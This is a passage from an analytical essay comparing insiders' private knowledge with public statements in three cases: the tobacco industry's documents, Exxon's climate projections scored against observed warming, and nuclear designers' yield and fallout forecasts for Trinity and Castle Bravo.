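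An appeals court upheld part of the judgment and vacated part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The findings are strong evidence about the companies but weaker evidence about individuals. Kessler attributed the deceptions to "different Defendants, at different times", as Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) records. Some of the evidence about individuals may also be gone. In 2004 Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents.

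### The hope of removing the harmful ingredient

Several insiders who accepted the danger also believed that chemists could remove it. This was a respectable view in 1953. Even Alton Ochsner, a surgeon and prominent critic of smoking, told Time that smoking might not be harmful if researchers could find and extract the cancer-causing agent in tobacco tar. That same year, a cigarette company's research director, unnamed in the record, imagined how a "cancer-free cigarette" would hurt the company's competitors.

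Wakeham told his colleagues in 1961 that nearly every class of compound in smoke contained carcinogens, and that flavour often came from the same classes. He still thought a low-carcinogen cigarette might be possible after seven to ten years of work. His department at Philip Morris grew to 500 scientists and technicians, and the company launched two brands with elaborate filters, but neither sold well. Yeaman had similar hopes for a filter under development at Brown and Williamson. He wrote in a confidential memo that if it worked, the company would have a strong moral obligation to share it with competitors, which suggests he cared about more than sales.

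The scientists were fairly realistic about the hazard, but their belief that they could make a safer cigarette looks motivated. A chemist who held it could accept that cigarettes caused cancer and still see his job as part of the solution. More than thirty years later, Wakeham said he had been "a little bit naive", though he explained this by saying that the critics had never wanted a safer cigarette. It is harder to believe that the companies were sincere in this hope for their later products. The judge found that they had marketed low-tar cigarettes as less harmful while their own records showed smokers switching to them instead of quitting.

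### Executives, lawyers and sincere doubt

Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who had represented the industry, recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the cancer claims were unsubstantiated and would eventually prove false. Jacobs had an interest in saying this, but it is plausible because Rutstein and Hueper also still had doubts then. Sincere belief is much less plausible by 1963, when Cullman said he thought cigarettes would eventually be "exonerated" and a Philip Morris marketing manager told The New Yorker that his colleagues thought the same.

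Cullman must have been informed. Kluger describes monthly seminars at which Wakeham briefed senior staff on technical matters, including health, and Cullman asked so many questions that the sessions often ran twice as long as planned. He may still have remained hopeful, as people with a lot to lose often do. But the surviving statements of confidence from Philip Morris's executives are public ones, so we can't tell from them whether he did.

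Clarence Cook Little, the scientist who led the industry's joint research committee, is more likely to have sincerely doubted that smoking caused disease. He testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved it carcinogenic and such work would waste time. His reasoning was circular, since without studies there would be no proof, but he did follow it when he spent the committee's money. The committee's doubt also partly reflected selection, because the companies chose its scientific advisory board, and the original board included nobody known to favour the link between cigarettes and disease. Even so, a later survey found that most of the scientists the committee funded had come to believe that smoking caused serious disease.

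In 1970, Philip Morris's research director said bluntly that the committee's purpose was to find evidence that, in the industry's view, contradicted the link between cigarettes and disease. An organisation that searches for evidence this way will bias the beliefs of some of its members, though probably not those of the research director, since he described the bias so clearly.

Industry money also reached outside experts. From 1962 Philip Morris gave $25,000 a year to the Sloan-Kettering Institute, a cancer research centre whose director, Frank Horsfall, played down the link between smoking and cancer to company officials. In 1964 a company executive wrote that the institute had begun stricter screening of statements by Ernst Wynder, a leading critic of smoking who worked there. If the executive was right, the companies were influencing the outside opinion that their own scientists' views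 are now compared with.

Fear of legal liability explains much of the tobacco industry's public position on smoking. Sincere doubters should have changed their minds, or at least their wording, as the evidence accumulated from 1954 to 1999, but the industry's position barely moved, and its liability stayed the same throughout. When Cullman admitted to a magazine that filters were a response to health worries, Philip Morris's general counsel objected. The industry's lawyers feared that claiming any benefit from less tar would concede that more tar did more harm.

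Lawyers also shaped the research. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that law firms working for the companies chose and funded studies of other possible causes of disease, such as genetics, stress and low-protein diets. Brown and Williamson's lawyers screened scientific reports from affiliated companies so that legal privilege would keep the reports from plaintiffs. In 1969 the research director at Reynolds assured the legal department that he would remove certain reports from the files if defending lawsuits required it. The Associated Press article *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted* noted that nothing presented in court on the day it covered suggested the company had done so. Yeaman was the exception among the lawyers, because he wanted the industry to put a warning on its packs voluntarily and opposed reassuring smokers without supporting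 research.

Of the eight writers (six in the table, plus those at Liggett and Lorillard), five fit concealment. Rodgman, Wakeham, the Liggett and Lorillard writers, and Yeaman on nicotine all wrote something that their companies or the trade association denied. The other three are unclear. Teague's "inconclusive" was compatible with the public claim that there was no proof, the British American Tobacco scientist was reporting other people's views, and an American trade association, not Gallaher, publicly denied the dog study. None of the eight shows motivated belief about whether smoking was dangerous, though Rodgman, Wakeham and Yeaman may show it about how easily the danger could be removed.

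Five in eight probably overstates concealment because of how plaintiffs' lawyers selected the best-known papers. The best evidence of sincere doubt that smoking was harmful would be a private letter in which an executive told a friend that cigarettes were harmless, and those lawyers had no reason to look for one.

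## Exxon's climate projections compared with later temperatures

Exxon's scientists forecast how fast the planet would warm. When checked against later temperatures, their forecasts were about as accurate as those of university and government scientists. Yet the company's chief executive was still saying publicly in 2013 that the main causes of climate change were uncertain.

### Exxon's research programme

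In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. He included a graph that the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. had published four months earlier. It showed carbon dioxide pushing the Earth into a "super-interglacial", hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Warming was the majority view at the time, and Supran and colleagues cite a count in which only about 14% of the scientific literature from 1965 to 1977 projected cooling.

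Exxon then started its own research. InsideClimate News reported in 2015 that, from 1979, the company's tanker Esso Atlantic carried instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and in surface seawater. Exxon wanted to know how much of the gas the oceans were absorbing, because that share would not stay in the air and warm the planet.

Exxon's scientists also worked on energy balance models, which calculate the planet's temperature from the energy coming in and going out, without simulating the weather. One version included an ocean that stores heat and so delays warming at the surface. Brian Flannery, who led that work, described it to colleagues as "state of the art".

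In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who managed the Exxon laboratory doing this modelling, wrote in an internal letter that a clear scientific consensus had emerged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. He said Exxon's own results agreed with this consensus, and argued that the company had an ethical responsibility to let its scientists publish them. They did publish, and Flannery's model appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy, where anyone could have found it.

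### Which projections the 2023 study tested

Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for projections that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels they were based on. They found 16, in seven internal memos written between 1977 and 1985 and five papers published between 1985 and 2003. Exxon scientists produced 12 of these projections, one on their own as part of the corporate planning department's forecasting in 1981 and 11 with academic co-authors. The other four came from outside Exxon and included one that Black had shown in 1977.

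Nearly all of the projections were graphs, so the researchers converted the lines into numbers. They fitted one straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the measured ones, from the year of the document to 2019 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. They averaged five temperature records to get the measured temperatures. They called a projection consistent with the measurements if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero.

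Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Some of the 16 are high and low variants from the same graph, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12 (83%). Four of the six failures forecast too little warming and two forecast too much. Wide error bars make it easier for a projection to pass this test. Both failures in the count of 12 were among the only three that had no error bars.

The 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C. The average for 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007 was 0.19°C, with an uncertainty of 0.03°C.

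### The skill score

A pass or fail doesn't tell us how close a forecast came. For that, Supran and colleagues used a skill score from Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, who had already tested the academic models. It compares a projection's error with the error of someone who forecast no change in temperature at all:

skill score = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the no-change forecast)

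Both are root-mean-square errors, a type of average that gives extra weight to large misses. If we compare one projected warming rate with one measured rate, the error is the size of the miss. Suppose the planet warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist had forecast 0.25°C. The scientist missed by 0.05°C and the no-change forecast missed by 0.20°C, so the score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. A forecast of 0.15°C would score the same. A forecast of 0.45°C would score −25%, which is worse than the no-change forecast.

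The 16 projections had an average skill score of 67%, and the 12 in-house ones averaged 72%. An average of 67% means the typical projection missed by about a third of the warming that occurred. That is respectable for forecasts running up to four decades ahead, though a forecast of no change is fairly easy to beat when the planet is warming.

The 1977 projection that Black showed the Management Committee scored −22%, which means that a forecast of no temperature change would have been slightly more accurate. Black was right about the direction of change, and the projection was someone else's work. But his briefing is often the first evidence cited that Exxon knew about global warming, and it contains the least accurate forecast in the collection.

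### Correcting for the carbon dioxide that actually accumulated

A temperature forecast depends on how much carbon dioxide the modeller expects people to emit and how strongly the modeller expects the climate to respond. A modeller may understand the physics well but misjudge future emissions, and errors can also cancel out. Hausfather and colleagues found cancelling errors in several 1970s models from outside Exxon. These models left out the oceans' slow uptake of heat, so they overestimated the climate's response, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and their temperature projections were about right.

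The second version of the score therefore looks at warming per unit of radiative forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is the warming a model implies by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the researchers calculated the forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later level to the starting level.

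Suppose the forecast of 0.25°C per decade assumed that forcing would rise by 0.5 watts per decade, but it rose by only 0.4. The model's implied response is 3.7 × 0.25/0.5, or 1.85°C. The real response is 3.7 × 0.20/0.4, which is also 1.85°C. The score rises from 75% to 100% because the model's response was correct and the forecast was too high only because the scientist overestimated emissions.

| Year | Where the projection appeared | Whose modelling | Skill score | Score corrected for forcing |
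|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Internal briefing | Outside | −22% | −49% |
| 1980 | Internal memo | Outside | 73% | 49% |
| 1982 | Internal briefing | Exxon alone | 82% | 37% |
| 1982 | Internal memo | Outside | 70% | 90% |
| 1985 | Internal update, first graph | Exxon and academics | 70% | 76% |
| 1985 | Internal update, second graph (high, middle and low carbon dioxide) | Exxon and academics | 87%, 71%, 46% | 69%, 77%, 90% |
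| 1985 | Published paper (high, middle and low carbon dioxide) | Exxon and academics | 28%, 99%, 64% | 92%, 89%, 77% |
| 1994 | Published paper | Exxon and academics | 97% | 89% |
| 1997 | Published paper | Exxon and academics | 93% | 34% |
| 2001 | Published paper | Outside | 84% | 81% |
| 2003 | Published paper, two graphs | Exxon and academics | 56%, 72% | 85%, 88% |

The correction leaves the overall average at 67% and raises the in-house average to 75%, but it changes some individual projections a great deal. The high scenario in the 1985 paper rises from 28% to 92%, because its physics was right but its emissions were wrong. The 1982 in-house projection falls from 82% to 37%, which means its close match with later temperatures was partly luck. That match is why critics of the company most like to reproduce the 1982 graph.

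After the correction, 12 of the 16 projections were consistent with observations. If each graph or table is counted only once, 9 of 12 were consistent, and the other three all forecast too much warming.

### Exxon's scientists beside outside experts

Supran and colleagues compare these scores with those of James Hansen, the NASA scientist who presented his projections to the US Congress in 1988. Hansen's three scenarios scored between 38% and 66%, or between 28% and 81% after correction. Hansen meant his high and low scenarios as extremes, and the scenarios in Exxon's 1985 paper range just as widely. His high and middle scenarios forecast too much warming, but both were consistent with observations once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing. The scores therefore don't show that Exxon had better climate scientists than NASA.

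The 18 academic and government projections are a better benchmark, and they averaged 69% on both versions of the score. In their main analysis, Hausfather and colleagues found 10 of 17 projections consistent with observations, and 14 after correction. Exxon's record is close to these results on every measure, slightly better on some and slightly worse on others.

After correction, the clearest errors in the Exxon scientists' projections made the climate respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. If working for an oil company had biased their judgement, we'd expect the opposite. They didn't exaggerate their uncertainty either. It was 21% in their average projection, against 16% for the academics, and the range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, they also estimated when the warming would stand out from natural variation.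 Their median estimate was 2000, plus or minus five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

So the divergence in this case was between the company's scientists and its public statements. In 1999 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2003 a company scientist co-authored the last two projections in the table, and in 2004 the company claimed that scientific uncertainty still limited its ability to judge the human role in recent climate change. These dates are too close for a later change of mind to explain the contradiction. The 2017 content analysis had already found the same contradiction in the company's advertisements. However, the scores don't show what Raymond himself believed. He may have distrusted his company's modellers, and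 the study contains no private statement of his to compare with the public ones.

### What the scores leave out

The 16 projections provide less evidence than their number suggests. Seven of the 12 in-house ones came from a single model in 1985. Leaving those seven out raises the in-house average from 72% to 80%, so they didn't inflate the result. But four of the remaining five start in 1994 or later, and over such short periods natural swings in temperature can make a forecast look more or less accurate than it is. The best evidence of what Exxon knew early on comes from a few graphs drawn between 1980 and 1985.

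The sample also includes only projections that someone chose to graph. A scientist who thought the subject was overblown would have had little reason to plot future temperatures, and a dismissive memo without numbers could not have been included. The scores therefore apply to a few climate modellers and not to the company's far more numerous engineers and geologists, whose opinions would have to be measured with surveys.

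Agreement between Exxon and outside experts is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two groups overlapped. Exxon's staff took four projections from outside papers and produced 11 with academic co-authors. The Exxon set includes two of the 18 academic and government projections, though Supran and colleagues found that removing them made a negligible difference. If the outside literature had missed something important about the climate, Exxon would very probably have missed it too.

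A forecast of warming doesn't show how much harm the forecaster expected, because two people can agree that the planet will warm by 0.2°C per decade and disagree about whether that is a disaster. In *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, Regunberg (2026) quotes a 1992 Exxon paper on oil operations in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada, which concluded that with less severe ice, offshore work would become "easier and less costly". Regunberg, a critic of the industry, treats the paper, which came out in a Massachusetts lawsuit, as proof of how well Exxon understood warming. It is good evidence of that, but it also shows that an insider could accept the science and see a business advantage in a warmer climate.

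Some Exxon scientists did warn about harm. Supran and colleagues note that their warnings to executives since 1977 included the phrase "potentially catastrophic". They also compared Exxon's estimates of the carbon budget, the amount of carbon people could still emit while keeping warming below 2°C, with recent calculations. Exxon's studies gave a range of 251 to 716 billion tonnes for 2015 to 2100, and the recent range is 442 to 651 billion. Estimating a carbon budget comes closer to judging danger than projecting temperatures does, but the 2°C limit is a political choice, and scientists can calculate the budget without accepting the limit.

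### ExxonMobil's response

ExxonMobil replied to the 2023 study by saying it had learned about the climate along with other scientists. It had made the same argument years earlier, when four attorneys general were investigating the company. Its spokesman Alan Jeffers said then that it was "not a credible thesis" that Exxon had definitive knowledge of human-caused warming before the world's scientists did, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*.

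The scores support Jeffers on this point, since Exxon's scientists did as well as outside experts but no better. This doesn't help the company much, because Supran and colleagues accuse it of publicly denying what scientists inside and outside the company already accepted, and it could do that without having made a secret discovery.

Critics can also point out that the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for this study, as it had for the 2017 one, and that Supran and Oreskes have supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. These interests matter less here than they did in the coding of advertisements, because Hausfather and colleagues had published the scoring method before anyone applied it to Exxon, and a sceptic can digitise the same graphs and repeat the calculation.

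ExxonMobil also won a related case in 2019, when New York's attorney general took it to trial for allegedly misleading investors about how it planned for climate risks. The state dropped its two fraud counts at the end of the trial, which ExxonMobil (2020) described in a court filing as effectively conceding that there was no evidence of intent. The judge then ruled for the company on the other two counts. The trial was about what ExxonMobil told investors about its planning, so it didn't settle whether the company had misled the public about climate science.

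### Other fossil fuel firms

Other companies and industries also knew of possible warming early. Supran and colleagues cite documents showing that the coal industry had known since at least the 1960s, electric utilities and the French oil company Total since at least the 1970s, and Shell since at least the 1980s. General Motors and Ford also knew by the 1970s.

Nobody has scored these firms' forecasts as Supran and colleagues scored Exxon's, partly because Exxon's papers contain the largest public collection of projections from any one company. The evidence on these firms mostly shows that someone in the firm or industry had heard of the problem, which is a lower standard than making an accurate forecast. It doesn't show how many colleagues took the warning seriously.

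### The documents in court

Cities, counties and states have filed dozens of lawsuits accusing oil companies of deceiving the public about climate change. Climate Solutions News (2026) reported in September that none of these governments' climate-damage cases had reached trial in nine years of litigation. No judge has yet evaluated Exxon's climate papers as Kessler evaluated the tobacco companies' papers.

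The outcome of the other suits may depend on one that Boulder, Colorado, brought in 2018 against ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed it to proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, the justices considered whether federal law blocks such suits and whether the case was ready for their review. They did not examine whether the companies had lied, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Grist's *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change* (2026) reported that Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with the states' suits against cigarette makers in the 1990s. Those suits made most of the tobacco archive public, so the ruling could also affect how many more oil company papers are released. The court had not ruled by 19 November,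 when *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order* (Riley, 2026) reported that another court was waiting for its decision.

Meanwhile, lower courts have ruled both for and against oil companies. On 8 October, a New York appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of New York City's consumer protection suit against ExxonMobil, Shell and BP (Bahn, Solorzano and Poncia, 2026, *Enviro Marketing Lessons From NY Greenwashing Ruling*). In Washington state, two Native American tribes accuse oil companies of playing down climate dangers for decades. A court official there refused the companies a quick appeal on 24 November, according to Adlin (2026), in *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*.

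The Massachusetts case has so far produced the most new evidence. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reported that the state's attorney general had filed previously undisclosed papers about the company's internal deliberations. The April 2026 filing includes the Beaufort Sea paper and sworn testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's former programme to make fuel from algae. According to Regunberg, lawyers asked Weissman about a 2018 press release that presented the fuel as a climate solution the company would soon produce at scale. Weissman called its claims "patently false" and said he had told the company so. The lawyers chose this passage to help their case, and it concerns a product rather than a temperature forecast. But it includes a scientist's testimony that he told the company its public statement was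 wrong, which the older documents often lack.

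## Nuclear weapons scientists' predictions compared with measured effects

Nuclear weapons designers learned within days of a test whether they had predicted the yield correctly, whereas Exxon's temperature forecasts took decades to check. The designers came within a few per cent on some devices and missed by a factor of two or more on others, usually because they underestimated the yield. Their most harmful errors were about other effects, such as where the fallout would land.

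### The Trinity forecasts

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The bomb used implosion, a new method in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a runaway chain reaction. In December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told his superiors to expect the equivalent of about 500 tons of TNT from the first implosion bomb. By the time of the test, theorists at Los Alamos expected roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tons.

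The scientists also ran a betting pool on the bomb's yield, at a dollar an entry. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose 300 tons; Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, chose 8,000; and Edward Teller chose 45,000. Isidor Rabi, a visiting physicist, won with 18,000 tons, which he chose because he arrived late and the other numbers were taken. Enrico Fermi offered a separate bet on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

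Early measurements of the Trinity test put its yield at about 18,600 tons of TNT. The US government later settled on 21,000, and in 2021 a team of weapons laboratory scientists raised the figure to 24,800, give or take 2,000, after re-analysing debris from the site. By that figure, the yield was 2.5 to 5 times what the theorists had predicted. The scientists' betting pool on the yield better shows how unsure they were, since Teller's guess was 150 times Oppenheimer's, though some of them may have bet for fun.

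### How powerful Castle Bravo was supposed to be

Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, was the first of six tests in the Marshall Islands known as Operation Castle. Its designers at Los Alamos were testing a solid fuel that would make hydrogen bombs light enough for aircraft to carry. Bravo released 15 megatons and is still the most powerful American test.

Accounts of the predicted yield of Castle Bravo differ. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its scientists predicted 6 to 7 megatons. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of these weapons, lists the best guess as 6 megatons and the range as 4 to 8. In *Castle Bravo revisited*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) describes 6 megatons as the maximum prediction.

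That last claim is hard to reconcile with Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a government history based on the test's records. They report that on 18 February 1954 the designers radioed the test's scientific leaders two estimates, a most probable yield and a maximum. The maximum was as high as 15 megatons, and was "not expected" but should be allowed for in safety planning. The most probable yield was substantially lower, which fits the usual figure of about 6 megatons.

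The range of 4 to 8 megatons and the limit of 15 may both be genuine, if the designers expected a yield within that range but couldn't rule out one as high as 15. In that case, Bravo's yield surprised them, but they had considered it possible. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test site, had allowed for more than 15 megatons when he decided how far away aircraft should stay. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

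### The lithium-7 explanation

Most accounts attribute Bravo's extra yield to a mistake about lithium. The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the rarer kind of lithium, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium, which releases energy and a fast neutron. About 60% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, which slow neutrons don't turn into tritium, and the designers supposedly treated it as inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium and tritium, leaving a neutron that can make more tritium from lithium-6. On this account, the bomb had much more usable fuel than its designers expected.

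Nuclear Weapon Archive explains Bravo's yield this way, and Ord and colleagues relied on the same explanation when they used the test to illustrate a flawed model. Bates and Chadwick (2024) call the explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*.

Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, agree that physicists knew little about the reaction at the time. A reaction's cross-section, measured in millibarns, describes how readily it happens. One of the first peer-reviewed papers on fast neutrons striking lithium appeared on the day of the Bravo test. It estimated 50 millibarns for one of the ways lithium-7 can produce tritium. By July, Los Alamos scientists had estimated 325 ± 75 millibarns for the whole process, close to the modern value of 302.

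So the designers' treatment of lithium-7 was crude, but when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern computer programs, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs hydrogen bombs, ran its own programs and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect errors elsewhere, perhaps in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say the reason may never be fully understood.

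Two laboratories' calculations are better evidence than a story that historians and physicists had repeated without recalculating anything, though outsiders can't check the calculations without secret design data. But lithium-7 may have mattered more in the second Castle test, Romeo, than in Bravo, a possibility Bates and Chadwick don't discuss. More than 90% of Romeo's lithium was lithium-7, and its yield exceeded the best estimate by an even larger factor than Bravo's did.

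If that account of Bravo is right, the test's yield is a poor example of an omitted pathway, because the reaction that the designers neglected didn't cause most of the error in the predicted yield. The test's fallout is a much better example.

### Why the fallout reached inhabited islands

A nuclear explosion at ground level pulverises rock and carries it upwards, and the radioactive pieces then fall back to earth. Bravo's planners knew this, but they assumed that debris carried into the stratosphere, which begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics, would stay up until it was too weakly radioactive and too scattered to hurt anyone. Fine dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed up there. The planners therefore calculated the fallout from a column of debris 15 miles wide that reached only to the bottom of the stratosphere.

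They were cautious about that column, allowing for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, including smaller particles than usual, and assuming that the plume would spread out more. These margins enlarged the danger zone but did not account for the debris above the column. The top of the real cloud grew to roughly 100 miles across, and coarse coral fell out of it within hours. Particles up to half a millimetre wide landed on Rongelap, an atoll more than 100 miles away. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet consider the most reliable, naval scientists later attributed about 90% of the fallout to the part of the cloud that the forecast had left out.

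The planners' assumption relied heavily on Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which monitors could account for only about 5% of the debris. The planners took this as evidence of safety because the missing 95% seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere. Wellerstein's simpler explanation, in *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014), is that most of the fallout blew north over open sea while the monitors mapped only what went south.

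Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. The planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and would no longer be dangerous by then, so they considered the question mainly academic.

Months before Bravo, naval scientists scaled up the fallout from a small Nevada test and calculated that the inhabited atolls were well outside the hazardous area. That result deserved little confidence, because Bravo was more than 13,000 times as powerful as the Nevada test. After Bravo, an Air Force officer named Lulejian claimed that the same scaling would have revealed the danger.

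Bravo's higher-than-predicted yield made the contamination worse but probably didn't cause it. Kunkle and Ristvet point to Union, a 6.9-megaton test later in the series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing. They conclude that Bravo would have contaminated the same atolls even if its yield had been close to the prediction.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave the public a different explanation on 31 March 1954, saying that the wind had shifted south of the predicted line. On 9 April the task force told the Commission that the differences between the forecast and actual winds were small. The test's commander and its scientific director wrote on 12 April that the forecast had been essentially correct. The important high-altitude winds had differed from it by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error, though in the wrong direction.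 The task force's weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look bad.

Kunkle and Ristvet suggest a more innocent explanation for what looks like concealment. On the day Strauss made his statement, the Commission's scientific advisers heard that the heavy fallout lay in a strip only about 20 miles wide, which a change of wind could have explained. That may excuse the original statement, but not the failure to correct it prominently afterwards. Wellerstein still gave a change of wind as the cause in 2014.

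A bad forecast would have done less harm if the planners had moved the islanders beforehand, as they had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike. For Castle, budget cuts and Mike's apparently harmless fallout led to a policy of making "every effort" to avoid evacuations. Believing that the atolls were safe saved money, which may have been part of the reason for the belief. But the planners rejected a proposal to worry less about wind direction, because nobody had proved that the stratosphere would trap the debris.

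Wellerstein blames "hubris and incompetence" and thinks the disaster was avoidable despite the uncertainties about yield and weather. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Department agency that inherited the task force's records, judge the task force less harshly. But the evacuation policy they document supports his view, because the planners left people living nearby without knowing how much fallout to expect from a bomb this size.

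Kunkle and Ristvet counted about 665 islanders who received excessive radiation. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives average doses of 175 rad on Rongelap, 69 on Ailinginae and 14 on Utirik. A dose of around 400 rad kills about half of untreated people. Evacuation of the islanders began two days after the explosion. Many of them suffered long-term illness. The fallout also reached 28 Americans at a weather station and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Fifth Lucky Dragon. One fisherman later died, though it is disputed whether the radiation or his medical treatment killed him.

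### Scoring the Castle series

The whole Castle series is a small test of how well the designers predicted yields. The predictions below come from Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the measured yields match those published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. All figures are in megatons.

| Test | Original best guess | Original range | Best guess after Bravo | Range after Bravo | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
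| Bravo | 6 | 4–8 | – | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 1.5–7 | 8 | 1.5–15 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.33–2.5 | 1.5 | 0.33–4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 | 1–6 | 5–10 | 1–18 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | – | 9.5 | 7.5–15 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1–2.5 | 2–3 | 1–5 | 1.69 |

Yankee has no original prediction because Los Alamos replaced the device after Bravo. Of the other five tests, only Nectar had a yield inside its original range. If we use the last prediction before each test, four of the six yields fell inside their ranges. Counting the 15-megaton safety limit as the top of Bravo's range would raise that to five.

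We can't tell from one out of five whether the designers were well calibrated, because the table doesn't include how often they expected their ranges to be right. If they meant each range to have a 90% chance of containing the result, the probability of getting no more than one right would be about 1 in 2,200, and we could conclude that they were badly overconfident. But if they meant each range to have only a 50% chance, the probability would be about 19%, and the result could easily be bad luck.

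These calculations also assume that the errors were independent, which they probably weren't. For example, Bravo was a scaled-down version of the Romeo device, so a mistake about one was likely to be a mistake about the other. The five tests therefore probably provide less evidence than five unrelated tests would.

More of the later predictions were right partly because their ranges were wider, which also made them less useful. Union's upper limit, for example, tripled from 6 to 18 megatons. The best guesses improved for Romeo and Union but got worse for Koon and Nectar. After Bravo, the scientists had raised their predictions for every remaining device, including Koon and Nectar, which didn't share Bravo's tendency to yield more than predicted. Koon, a Livermore design, failed because neutrons from its first stage heated the fuel too early. Nectar got about 80% of its energy from fission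 and was a relatively low-risk design.

The errors in the original predictions don't look like wishful thinking. Weapons designers generally want a large yield, so wishful predictions would tend to be too high, but three of the four results that fell outside their original ranges were above them. Los Alamos had so little confidence in the Romeo device that it was still considering not testing it in October 1953.

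### Predictions that held up

The designers had predicted Ivy Mike's yield much more accurately, even though it was the first full-scale test of its kind. They expected 10 megatons, with a small chance of 50, and it released 10.4. Nectar's yield was within about 6% of the original best estimate.

They also took some unusual dangers seriously, and consulted outside experts about one of them. In September 1952 the scientific leaders of the Mike test met oceanographers from the Scripps Institution, soil engineers from Harvard and others to discuss whether the explosion could cause an underwater landslide and a tsunami. The Scripps scientists wrote that they could not rule this out. The participants considered the chance too small to justify major changes to the test, but recommended precautions and warnings to populated areas if necessary. Kunkle and Ristvet report that no test at a Pacific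 atoll produced a damaging tsunami, though that doesn't prove the risk was small.

Nuclear weapons scientists were right to reject one warning from inside the programme. In 1953 Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, argued that very large explosions might set off lasting weather disturbances, including typhoons. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, doubted it, but asked the US Weather Bureau to review the idea and ordered a study of the Castle tests. The study found more high cloud but no lasting disturbances. Pate underestimated the danger from fallout, however. He was a leading advocate of the theory that it would stay in the stratosphere, and he had proposed worrying less about the wind.

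### Radiation sickness at Hiroshima

In the weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Japanese doctors saw people with no serious injuries fall ill and die. Groves initially dismissed reports of radiation sickness as propaganda, and in November he told a Senate committee that doctors said radiation was a very pleasant way to die.

In a 2012 article on radiation and the decision to use the bomb, the historian Sean Malloy argued that the project's scientists had known enough to foresee these deaths. Oppenheimer had written in May 1945 that the radiation would probably be lethal within about six-tenths of a mile. But many of his colleagues assumed that the blast would kill anyone that close, so they paid little attention to what radiation would do to survivors. Secrecy also separated the project's medical researchers from the people planning the attack.

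Some outsiders had given the danger more attention. In 1940, before Britain had a bomb project, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, warned the British government that radiation from an atomic bomb could kill people even after the explosion. Since Oppenheimer's estimate was available in Los Alamos, secrecy and lack of interest explain the failure better than the possibility that scientists there had overlooked radiation as a cause of harm.

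### Fire damage in war plans

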